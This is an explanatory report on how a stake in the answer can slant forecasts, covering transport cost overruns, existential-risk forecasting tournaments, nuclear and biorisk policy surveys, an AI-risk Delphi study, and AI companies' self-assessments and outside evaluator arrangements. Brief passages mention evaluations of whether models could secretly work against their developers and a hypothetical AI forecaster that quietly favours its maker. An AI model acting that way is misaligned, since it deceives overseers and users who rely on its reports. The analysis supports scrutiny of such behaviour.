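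The choice of comparison matters just as much for mitigation options. The sewage network might detect a new pathogen three weeks earlier than if there were no monitoring, but only two days earlier than cheaper tests of hospital patients would. The team could report only the three-week figure without saying anything false, so the foundation has to choose the comparison itself before it asks for an estimate.

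### Railways that cost more and carry fewer people

The promoters of large transport projects are in a similar position to the sewage team. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, compared the final construction costs of 258 projects in 20 countries with their budgets when the decision to build was made. Costs exceeded the budget in 86% of cases. The average overrun was 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

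Traffic forecasts were wrong too, but not always in the promoters' favour. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), a later paper by Flyvbjerg, reports that on average railways carried 51% fewer passengers than forecast, while roads carried 9.5% more vehicles. The railway figure comes from only 25 projects and leaves out two German ones with unusual results. *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013) puts the shortfall at about 40% with those two included.

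Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argue that lying, or "strategic misrepresentation", best explains the cost overruns. If the errors were honest, they say, estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and should improve with experience. They reject sincere optimism as an explanation because they find it implausible that a whole profession would fail to learn for 70 years. They also point to incentives. Railways often have to compete for government grants, whereas American states receive most federal highway money by formula and gain less from an attractive estimate.

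The most direct evidence comes from the planning scholar Martin Wachs, who interviewed people who had worked on American public transport projects. Planners, engineers and economists told him they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But Wachs studied few projects and acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. In Flyvbjerg and colleagues' study of traffic forecasts, deliberate slanting was the second most common explanation for errors in rail forecasts. Some explanations came from project managers and others from researchers, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not fully separate them, so the count may partly reflect what researchers already believed.

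None of these studies compares a promoter's estimate with a disinterested forecaster's for the same project. Roads are the closest to a comparison group, but the costs of railways and tunnels may also be harder to estimate. Flyvbjerg and colleagues say they have not conclusively proved that lying is the main cause.

### How honest forecasts can look dishonest

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, show that one-sided errors in the forecasts for completed projects do not prove that the forecasting was biased. Even if forecasts for all proposed projects are right on average, those for the projects that governments choose to build will tend to be too favourable, because a government is more likely to choose a project whose merits someone has overestimated. Nobody learns how the rejected projects would have turned out.

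An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a government picks the 100 projects with the highest forecasts from a list of 461, the numbers Eliasson and Fosgerau use in a simulation based on Swedish transport plans. Every project is really worth 100 points, and the forecasts are unbiased, with errors that have a standard deviation of 20 points. The chosen projects will have an average forecast of about 127, so they will fall short of their forecasts by about 27 points on average, even though nobody lied or was too optimistic.

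Projects usually differ in quality, which makes the disappointment smaller. If their true worth also has a standard deviation of 20 points, the chosen projects will have an average forecast of about 138 and an average true worth of about 119. The government still does better using the forecasts than choosing at random, which would give an average worth of 100. Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that this holds generally, as long as better projects tend to get better forecasts.

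Eliasson and Fosgerau also prove that disappointment grows as selection becomes stricter. This weakens the comparison between railways and roads. If railway projects face more competition for money, the ones chosen will have larger overruns, whether their promoters lied or the government picked estimates that were low by chance. Experience won't necessarily fix the problem either, unless it makes forecasts more precise. However, selection can't account for planners who admit to changing their figures. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that deception happens, but argue that the size of the overruns doesn't show how much of it there is.

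Other critics dispute the measurements. Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer to compare final costs with the budget when the contract is signed, a later baseline that gives smaller overruns. According to TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises*, they say that no evidence supports either delusion or deception as the main explanation. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) reply in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, defending the earlier budget because governments base their decision on it. That is the right baseline for judging whether the decision-maker was well informed. They concede that their sample is not representative, but expect the true overruns to be larger, partly because managers of the worst projects have reason to withhold their data.

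By 2018, Flyvbjerg and his colleagues were blaming overruns on "behavioral bias", which covers sincere optimism as well as misrepresentation. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, object that the evidence for such optimism rests on flawed methods. The overruns are well documented, but the right remedy depends on their cause. Boutilier's compensation might stop a promoter from lying, but it would not address selection.

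### Forecasting from similar projects

A government can correct for an overrun without knowing its cause. In reference class forecasting, the forecaster finds a group of similar past projects, works out how their results were distributed, and places the new project in that distribution. The details of the new project matter only if they show that it differs from the others.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues illustrate the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped a team write a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated they would need 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had taken. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. The expert had known these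 facts when he gave his first estimate but had not thought to use them.

Governments can apply the same idea by adding a standard percentage, called an uplift, to every estimate. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that a uniform uplift makes budgets more realistic but doesn't change which projects look best. Suppose promoters estimate that a railway will cost $100 million and a road $110 million. Adding 28% to both leaves the railway cheaper. Adding 45% to the railway and 20% to the road gives $145 million and $132 million, so the road becomes cheaper. Setting a different uplift for each type of project requires separate records for railways and roads.

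Promoters can also learn to expect the uplift. A promoter who wants the government to see $100 million after a 45% uplift can quote $69 million. Precise numbers are worthless in Crawford and Sobel's model for the same reason. It is safer to ignore the promoter's figure and start from what finished railways of the same length cost. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues say that reference class forecasting is more accurate than conventional methods, but they helped develop it for the British government, so they too have an interest in the answer.

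An expert's reputation is no substitute for a record of accurate forecasts, even when a foundation has no record of similar projects to consult. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock compared experts' political and economic forecasts with what later happened, and found that the more prominent experts tended to be less accurate. One likely reason is that the media prefer confident people with a simple story, who are also slower to change their minds, so fame itself may not cause the poor judgment.

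### Why a correction factor does not carry over

The numbers in these records are not a sound basis for adjusting estimates about existential risk. Railways carried about half the passengers forecast, but that does not justify halving every benefit that an advocate claims. The slant differed between railways and roads, and between an analyst's recommendation and the same analyst's earnings forecast. Each correction came from many similar cases with known results.

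The foundation may find such cases for parts of the sewage network. It can estimate the cost from the final bills of other laboratory networks, and it may find records comparing detection rates in trials with those in regular use. But it can't correct its estimate of how much the network lowers the risk in this way, because there is no group of past extinctions, some with such a network and some without, to compare.

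Even if every applicant is honest, a foundation that funds the most promising of many proposals should expect them to do less good than forecast. In the second transport example, the chosen projects' forecasts were 38 points above the average for all projects, but their true worth was only 19 points above it. True worth varied exactly as much as the errors did, so the right correction was to halve the forecasts' distance from the average. If errors vary more than true benefits, which seems likely for existential risk, the correction should be larger. To calculate it, the foundation would need to know how large the errors usually are, which it could learn only by comparing past estimates with results.

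## Tournaments and surveys that ask how much measures would help

There are many estimates of extinction risk, but no results to compare them with. In studies since 2022, researchers have asked several hundred specialists how likely various disasters are and how much certain measures would help. Most of these studies also included superforecasters, who have no programme to defend. Comparing the two groups' answers can't show which group is right, but it gives some idea of what the specialists' figures depend on.

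### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, then revised them in teams, where they explained their reasoning in writing and tried to persuade each other.

For questions that would take decades to resolve, the organisers used reciprocal scoring. They paid bonuses to participants who both wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. This gave anyone with a convincing argument a financial reason to share it. But participants gave their own estimates separately from these predictions, so they could exaggerate their own estimates for 2100 without reducing their bonuses.

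The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning roughly 800 million deaths or more, the figures were 20% and 9%. The groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that it would cause extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. (Karger gives the superforecasters' figure as 0.3%, which makes the gap tenfold.) Few participants, even among the most active, changed their minds after months of argument.

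The gap may arise partly because people who already fear AI are more likely to study it. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts were also much more likely to drop out (51% versus 19%), so those who finished may not have been typical even of the experts who signed up. Taking the median does little to correct for this kind of selection. If alarmed experts say 10% and the others say 0.5%, the median of a 100-person panel is 10% when 60 members are alarmed and 0.5% when 40 are.

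Selection is a separate problem from having a stake in the answer. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war, which suggests that competition for money wasn't the main cause of the high AI estimates. Someone who only wanted more money for AI research would have had no reason to exaggerate the other risks. A general belief that civilisation is fragile explains the pattern better, although a shared stake in funding for existential risk as a whole would also produce it.

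The superforecasters may instead have been too cautious. They earned their reputations on questions that resolved within about two years, a period in which most things stay roughly the same. A habit of expecting little change could mislead them about a technology that is changing quickly.

Some of the tournament's short-run questions have now resolved, and the results support this explanation for AI but not in general. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 of 172 questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including this one, superforecasters gave what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave it 24.6%.

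The experts did worse on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year. Superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, so their better record on AI could mean that they understood it better, or just that they expected rapid progress in whatever they studied.

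Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simple rules such as predicting no change or extending the existing trend. Accuracy also barely correlated with views on long-term risk, so the foundation can't use these results to choose between 3% and 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that weak incentives helped keep the groups apart. They argue that people look for evidence to confirm what they already think when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As expected under this explanation, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were.

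Honest disagreement could also explain these results. Two people can agree about how well AI will do on a mathematics test in 2024 but disagree about whether anyone could control a far more capable system in 2060. No test score in the meantime would show which of them was right.

The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of every risk. This may only show that people with typical opinions find it easier to guess what is typical, not that the lower figures are more accurate. Suppose the median forecast is 1%, and everyone's guess about it falls halfway between that figure and their own belief. Someone who believes the risk is 1% guesses the median correctly, while someone who believes it is 9% guesses 5%. The first person scores better even if the true risk is 9%.

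### Six policies against nuclear war

The tournament was mainly about the size of the risks. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked directly about measures to reduce one of them. They surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 superforecasters about the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters.

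In a second survey, nearly all of the same people estimated how much specific policies would change that risk. Williams and colleagues told them to count only what a policy would cause and to ignore anything its adoption might reveal about relations between countries. This avoids the confusion in the mask-mandate example.

The table gives median estimates for the six policies that everyone considered. A crisis network would give leaders of all nuclear-armed states a secure way to talk to each other. In a failsafe review, each state would look for ways its own systems could cause an accidental or mistaken launch. Absolute reductions are in percentage points. The last column gives the share of specialists who ranked the policy among the three they would most like governments to adopt, out of nine.

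| Policy | Specialists: relative reduction | Specialists: absolute reduction | Superforecasters: relative reduction | Superforecasters: absolute reduction | Specialists' top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | 25% | 0.85 | 15% | 0.1 | 58% |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% | 0.5 | 10% | 0.1 | 50% |
| Limits on AI in nuclear command systems | 20% | 0.5 | 7% | 0.04 | 39% |
| Ratified ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 0.05 | 5% | 0.01 | 41% |
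| End to the US president's sole authority to launch | 10% | 0.1 | 3% | 0.02 | 13% |
| Treaty to stop making bomb material | 9% | 0.01 | 3% | 0.01 | 28% |
| All six together | 50% | 2 | 42% | 0.3 | – |

The two groups nearly agreed on the relative effect of the whole package, which they thought would roughly halve the risk. But the specialists expected an absolute reduction almost seven times as large, mainly because their baseline estimate of the risk was higher. A funder who heard only the relative figure would miss most of the disagreement about what the package was worth.

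Williams and colleagues also asked how much a $500 million grant to a non-profit organisation would raise the chance of a policy being adopted. For the crisis network, the median specialist estimated a rise from 15% to 25%, and the median superforecaster a rise from 10% to 18%. As a rough estimate, multiplying these increases by the median absolute reductions in risk gives a fall in the risk of catastrophe of 0.085 percentage points on the specialists' figures and 0.008 on the superforecasters'. If a catastrophe kills 10 million people, the grant would cost about $59,000 per life saved on the specialists' figures and about $625,000 on the superforecasters'. A funder willing to pay $100,000 per life would therefore approve the grant if it relied on the specialists, but not if it relied on the superforecasters.

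The study had several safeguards against slanted answers. To find a range of opinions, Williams and colleagues asked people to nominate two others who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. They recorded where the specialists worked, most often universities and think tanks. They also asked about four disputed issues, including whether nuclear deterrence is fragile and whether total disarmament is desirable. Specialists and superforecasters didn't differ significantly on any, so opposing views on deterrence or disarmament probably don't explain the fivefold gap in their baselines. But with only 41 superforecasters, the study could have missed moderate differences.

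Williams and colleagues tested whether specialists exaggerated the importance of the conflict they knew best. Each specialist chose one of four conflicts to answer questions on, and everyone divided 100% among the possible causes of a nuclear catastrophe. The 15 who chose the Korean peninsula gave it a median of 28%, compared with 20% from everybody else (p = 0.01). Those who chose Russia and NATO, or China and the United States, also gave their own conflict a higher share, but these differences could easily have been due to chance. There was no difference for India and Pakistan. This is slight evidence that specialists give more weight to their own subject, and greater knowledge could explain it as well as self-interest could. Since the shares had to add up to 100%, the test also can't show whether nuclear specialists as a group exaggerate the danger of nuclear war.

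Asking separately for estimates and preferences was probably the best safeguard. The median specialist estimated that a test ban and an end to the president's sole authority would each lower the risk by 10%, but 41% ranked the test ban among their top three policies and only 13% ranked the change to presidential authority that highly. More specialists also favoured the test ban than limits on AI, although the median estimate of the risk reduction from AI limits was twice as high. The specialists' estimates therefore did not simply follow their preferences. Someone who wants a test ban for other reasons can say so in the ranking and has less need to inflate its effect on the risk.

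The main weakness is that nobody scored the estimates of what the policies would do, so a specialist could have doubled their estimate of a favourite policy's benefit without penalty. Participants earned an average of $525 for their time, and the organisers promised further prizes for good explanations and for accuracy on some questions. They used reciprocal scoring only for the overall risk and for five events that might happen by 2030.

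People with a stake in the answer can also influence which policies a survey includes. Williams and colleagues drew on proposals from organisations that work on nuclear risk, including Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study. Analysts at the Open Nuclear Network, where three of the study's authors worked, helped choose the final list. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the list may not cover the full range of opinion. Even honest participants can't make up for missing policies, because they can only judge the ones on the list.

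### Safeguards against biological attack

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the 2025 study of AI and biological risk, used a similar method. Its experts and generalist forecasters considered a future in which AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus. According to the institute's summary, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 1.25% in that future. With two kinds of safeguard, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline.

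The first safeguard was to keep the most advanced AI models under their developers' control and make those models harder to trick into giving dangerous help. The second was to legally require synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders. Together, the two safeguards lowered the forecast annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%.

That benefit depends on AI becoming capable enough to need the safeguards. They are worth 0.085 points on average if the chance of this is 10%, and 0.425 points if it is 50%. The experts underestimated how soon AI would improve. Most thought that no AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving until after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Passing a written test is much easier than enabling half the population to make a virus,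 but experts who underestimate AI's progress also tend to underestimate the value of the safeguards.

Of the experts in the study, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory biology alone. Comparing the last two groups could reveal a slant, because biosecurity researchers benefit when people worry about attacks, while laboratory biologists must put up with screening when they order DNA. But the summary gives only one median for all the experts. According to the summary, the generalists also expected the safeguards to reduce the risk substantially, which is some reassurance, though generalists may defer to experts on such a technical subject.

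A later project compared the same kinds of people on a question with a known answer. Active Site, a research organisation, ran a randomised trial of whether access to large language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the estimates moved noticeably closer together.

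This is more agreement than months of argument produced in 2022, perhaps because a trial result is more persuasive than another person's reasoning. But the forecasters had seen each other's estimates as well, so some of them may just have moved towards the group. The trial also settled only part of the question, because nobody can check how a trial result translates into the chance of an outbreak. The forecasters thought that a future trial in which AI made people five times as successful would imply that this chance had doubled.

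### The Delphi study of AI risks

In the Delphi method, experts answer questions anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi study that researchers at MIT FutureTech and elsewhere ran between September and November 2025. The study covered 24 risks, and its 272 experts, from 37 countries, each rated only the risks they said they knew about.

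For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this once for a future with no further measures against AI risks, and once for a future in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address them.

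The estimates fell for every risk. The average estimated chance of catastrophe dropped from 21.5% to 12% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for reckless competition between developers. In the second future, all 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

We can learn little about any actual measure from these reductions. The researchers kept the description short to avoid steering people towards a particular budget, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies. The wording also assumes that the efforts would achieve something, since they couldn't be cost-effective otherwise. For the largest risks, the estimates fell by roughly 40% to 60%. The nuclear specialists also thought that their package of six policies would halve the risk. People may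 tend to say "about half" when they believe in a set of measures but can't calculate its effect.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions a similar problem with comparing the reductions. The largest risks fell by the most percentage points, which could mean they are the easiest to reduce or only that they started higher. If every expert had halved every estimate, a 20% risk would have fallen by 10 points and a 10% risk by 5, even if no expert thought either was easier to reduce.

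The study did less than the nuclear survey to guard against bias from experts with a stake in the answer. Its published methods describe no reward for accuracy. Some experts nominated themselves, and all of them decided which risks they were qualified to judge. The researchers acknowledge that experts who nominate themselves may be more worried than others, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in.

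They also acknowledge that some panel members may work for organisations with an interest in AI policy, but say that anonymity and averaging limited the effect. Anonymity lets an employee of an AI company contradict the company's position without fear, but it also prevents readers from taking into account who gave each answer. Averaging limits any one person's influence but doesn't correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

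An average also gives extreme answers more influence than a median does. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk. If 32 people say 10% and two say 100%, the average is 15.3%, while the median stays at 10%. With 163 people, the same two answers would raise the average only to 11.1%. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reports that two of the panel members worked for Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded the study. Nothing suggests that they slanted their answers, and the researchers say the bank reviewed the study's design but didn't influence its data or conclusions. Reporting medians would still have made possible bias from these two members less of a concern.

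The study also mixed estimates with recommendations. Many panel members are named as authors on the final paper, which calls for "urgent, concrete action" and favours regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. The survey included no question about whether any of these would work. A panel member who wanted stricter rules could have expected higher estimates to strengthen the paper's case for such rules.

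### Whether these probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any use of such numbers for extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), which they reposted more than two years later, they argue that no validated method produces the numbers. They think the effect is misleading, but say they are not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead. They do not object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on another of its projects, a panel that forecasts AI progress.

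Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most trustworthy probabilities come from past cases or a reliable theory. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in judging whether humans could lose control of a machine more capable than they are. There is also no theory for calculating the risk. They conclude that numerical estimates of the risk give vague intuitions a false appearance of precision.

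There is good evidence that these estimates are unstable. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes eight forecasters with excellent records who estimated, in March 2022, the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. The highest estimate was 4 million times the lowest. The wording of a question can matter almost as much. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that, in a public survey connected with the 2022 tournament, people who gave their answers as odds, such as 1 in 1,000, put the chance of extinction about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the organisers, but that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible to it.

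Williams and colleagues accept much of this. They say that most of the evidence for forecasters' skill comes from questions that resolve within about six months, and that forecasts of catastrophe have differed by several orders of magnitude. They defend numbers mainly because words are worse. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, US military chiefs put the chance of success at 30% but told President Kennedy it was "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that success was likely. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. With numbers, two people can at least see how far they disagree, even if neither can prove the other wrong.

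Both sides have a point, because a number can show what people disagree about and still be too unreliable to justify a decision. In the nuclear survey, specialists and superforecasters disagreed much more about the size of the danger than about the relative effect of the policies. Knowing this helps a funder decide what to investigate next, even if both groups' baselines are wrong.

Narayanan and Kapoor also limit their objection to governments, which have to justify their decisions to the people they burden, such as developers whom a law might bar from releasing their models openly. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. A foundation spending its own money on sewage testing would fall into that group, but the full objection would apply if it used the same estimates to lobby for a law.

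Without a validated method, it is also harder to detect a slant. An auditor in Gujarat who invented a reading could be caught if an engineering college measured the same chimney, but estimates of existential risk can't be checked this way. If honest estimates of a risk range from 0.38% to 3%, someone who believes 0.5% can say 3% and still be within that range. Researchers can't tell this person from a sincere pessimist by the number alone. At best, they can look for patterns across many answers, as Williams and colleagues did when they compared people who had chosen a conflict of interest with people who hadn't.

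### Asking an AI system instead

An AI system has no salary, grant or reputation to protect. *Foresight Arena*, which scores AI forecasters on ordinary questions, shows that organisers can test them in much the same way as people. But AI systems learn from text that people wrote, and much of the writing about extinction comes from people worried enough to write about it. A system trained to match expert forecasts will give a figure of about 3% for extinction caused by AI, and one trained to match superforecasters will give about 0.38%, so neither figure would be independent evidence.

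The company that makes the system may also have a stake. It could lose sales if its system's answers made the AI models it sells look dangerous, or gain if they made the safety work it promotes look necessary. The answers can also become slanted without anyone intending it, because staff who judge them during training may prefer those that match their own views.

Researchers can test an AI forecaster for favouritism by questioning it thousands of times, whereas a human expert would notice the test by the second question. They could describe a safeguard, say that the AI's own maker had developed it, and ask how much it would lower the risk. They could then repeat the question with a competitor named as the developer. If the estimates averaged 30% in the first case and 20% in the second, the difference would directly measure the AI's favouritism towards its maker.

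This test would miss any slant that didn't depend on the name. A system that underestimated the danger of all AI models would treat both companies' safeguards alike and pass. Taking the median answer from a thousand copies of the system wouldn't help either, since they would all have been trained on the same text. A foundation could compare systems from developers with different interests, but these may have been trained on much of the same text too.

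## Cases: laboratories and forecasters who also argue for policies

The companies that build advanced AI systems publish their own assessments of how dangerous those systems are and how well their safeguards work. They know more about this than anyone else, but billions of dollars can depend on what they conclude. Some independent forecasters, funders and employees also stand to gain from a high or low estimate. These interests are a reason to check the reports, which may still be accurate.

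### AI companies that judge their own safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, release each major model with a "system card" that describes the model's abilities, the company's tests and its safeguards. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover several models. In both kinds of document, the company decides what counts as an acceptable result, and an acceptable result allows it to sell the model.

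That gives it a reason to understate danger, because delays reduce sales and admitting that a model has crossed a danger threshold can commit a company to expensive precautions. In November 2026 Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

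A company can also benefit from exaggerating the risk, because calling its model dangerously capable advertises the model's capability. Warnings may earn the company a reputation for candour and a say in writing the rules, and rules that cost every developer the same amount hurt small rivals most. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that for some people, forecasts of catastrophe might be partly a marketing strategy. She gave no evidence that any particular company does this, and she thinks people honestly differ in their appetite for risk.

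A reader therefore can't correct a company's figure by a standard amount. If a company reports a 1% risk and is equally likely to have halved or doubled the true figure, the true figure is either 2% or 0.5%. In Crawford and Sobel's model the listener knows which way the adviser is biased, but here the reader doesn't, so somebody has to look at the evidence.

METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a section of the February report about the risks of using AI to automate AI research, and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of a model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown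 that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. These objections concern Anthropic's argument and don't show that the risk was high.

The next report, in August, shows how a company can mislead readers without stating anything false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR also read, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

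Suppose, as an invented example, that an estimate of 1.97 has a symmetrical error with a standard deviation of 0.3. "Not yet 2" accurately summarizes the central estimate, but there is a 46% chance that the true figure is above 2. Anthropic's own view of the error would make that chance somewhat lower, but without the missing sentence, readers of the public version could not know that the chance was worth considering.

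In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also stated, as KSL reports, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which was a figure behind Anthropic's conclusion. METR could find this understatement only because Anthropic had shown it the private version, which a company intent on concealment would not have done.

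The public still can't repeat the check. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR explains that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were removed because they were commercially sensitive and because they could show other developers how to go faster. The second reason may well be sound, but the company's commercial interest and its stated safety concern both favour secrecy, so a reader can't tell how much each contributed. METR did the next best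 thing and listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR also has a stake in the results. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for these assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. It needs their continued cooperation, which gives it a reason to be gentle, while donors who worry about AI may prefer alarming results. The result seems to have surprised METR's own staff. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they had not expected much acceleration but concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

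### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to work with independent auditors or evaluators. By late November both had started doing so, on rather different terms.

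| Company | Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can't veto findings, but can remove defined kinds of information |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model tests, including adversarial ones | Early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR |
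| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold some information |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
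| OpenAI | Goodfire | Models' behaviour during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

METR's position at Anthropic is the strongest of these. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. If Anthropic removes something from a report, METR can publicly question the decision without revealing what was removed. That matters because both companies had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets.

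Both companies choose their own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. Since the arrangements are voluntary, a company that dislikes an evaluator's findings can pick a different evaluator next time. Anthropic compares its arrangement with the inspectors whom regulators station in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a regulator chooses those inspectors, and the bank can't dismiss them.

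In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees, but it has a partnership to protect. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory while doing other significant business with it.

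The sharpest criticism concerns OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an evaluator's team. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. For example, if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. No evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

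Mother Jones also has a stake, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, as the article discloses. Readers can allow for that by looking at the programme's terms instead of the article's tone. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the terms much as Mother Jones does, although he welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible evaluators. He considers it plausible that the terms satisfy the White House agreement, but not Altman's pledge.

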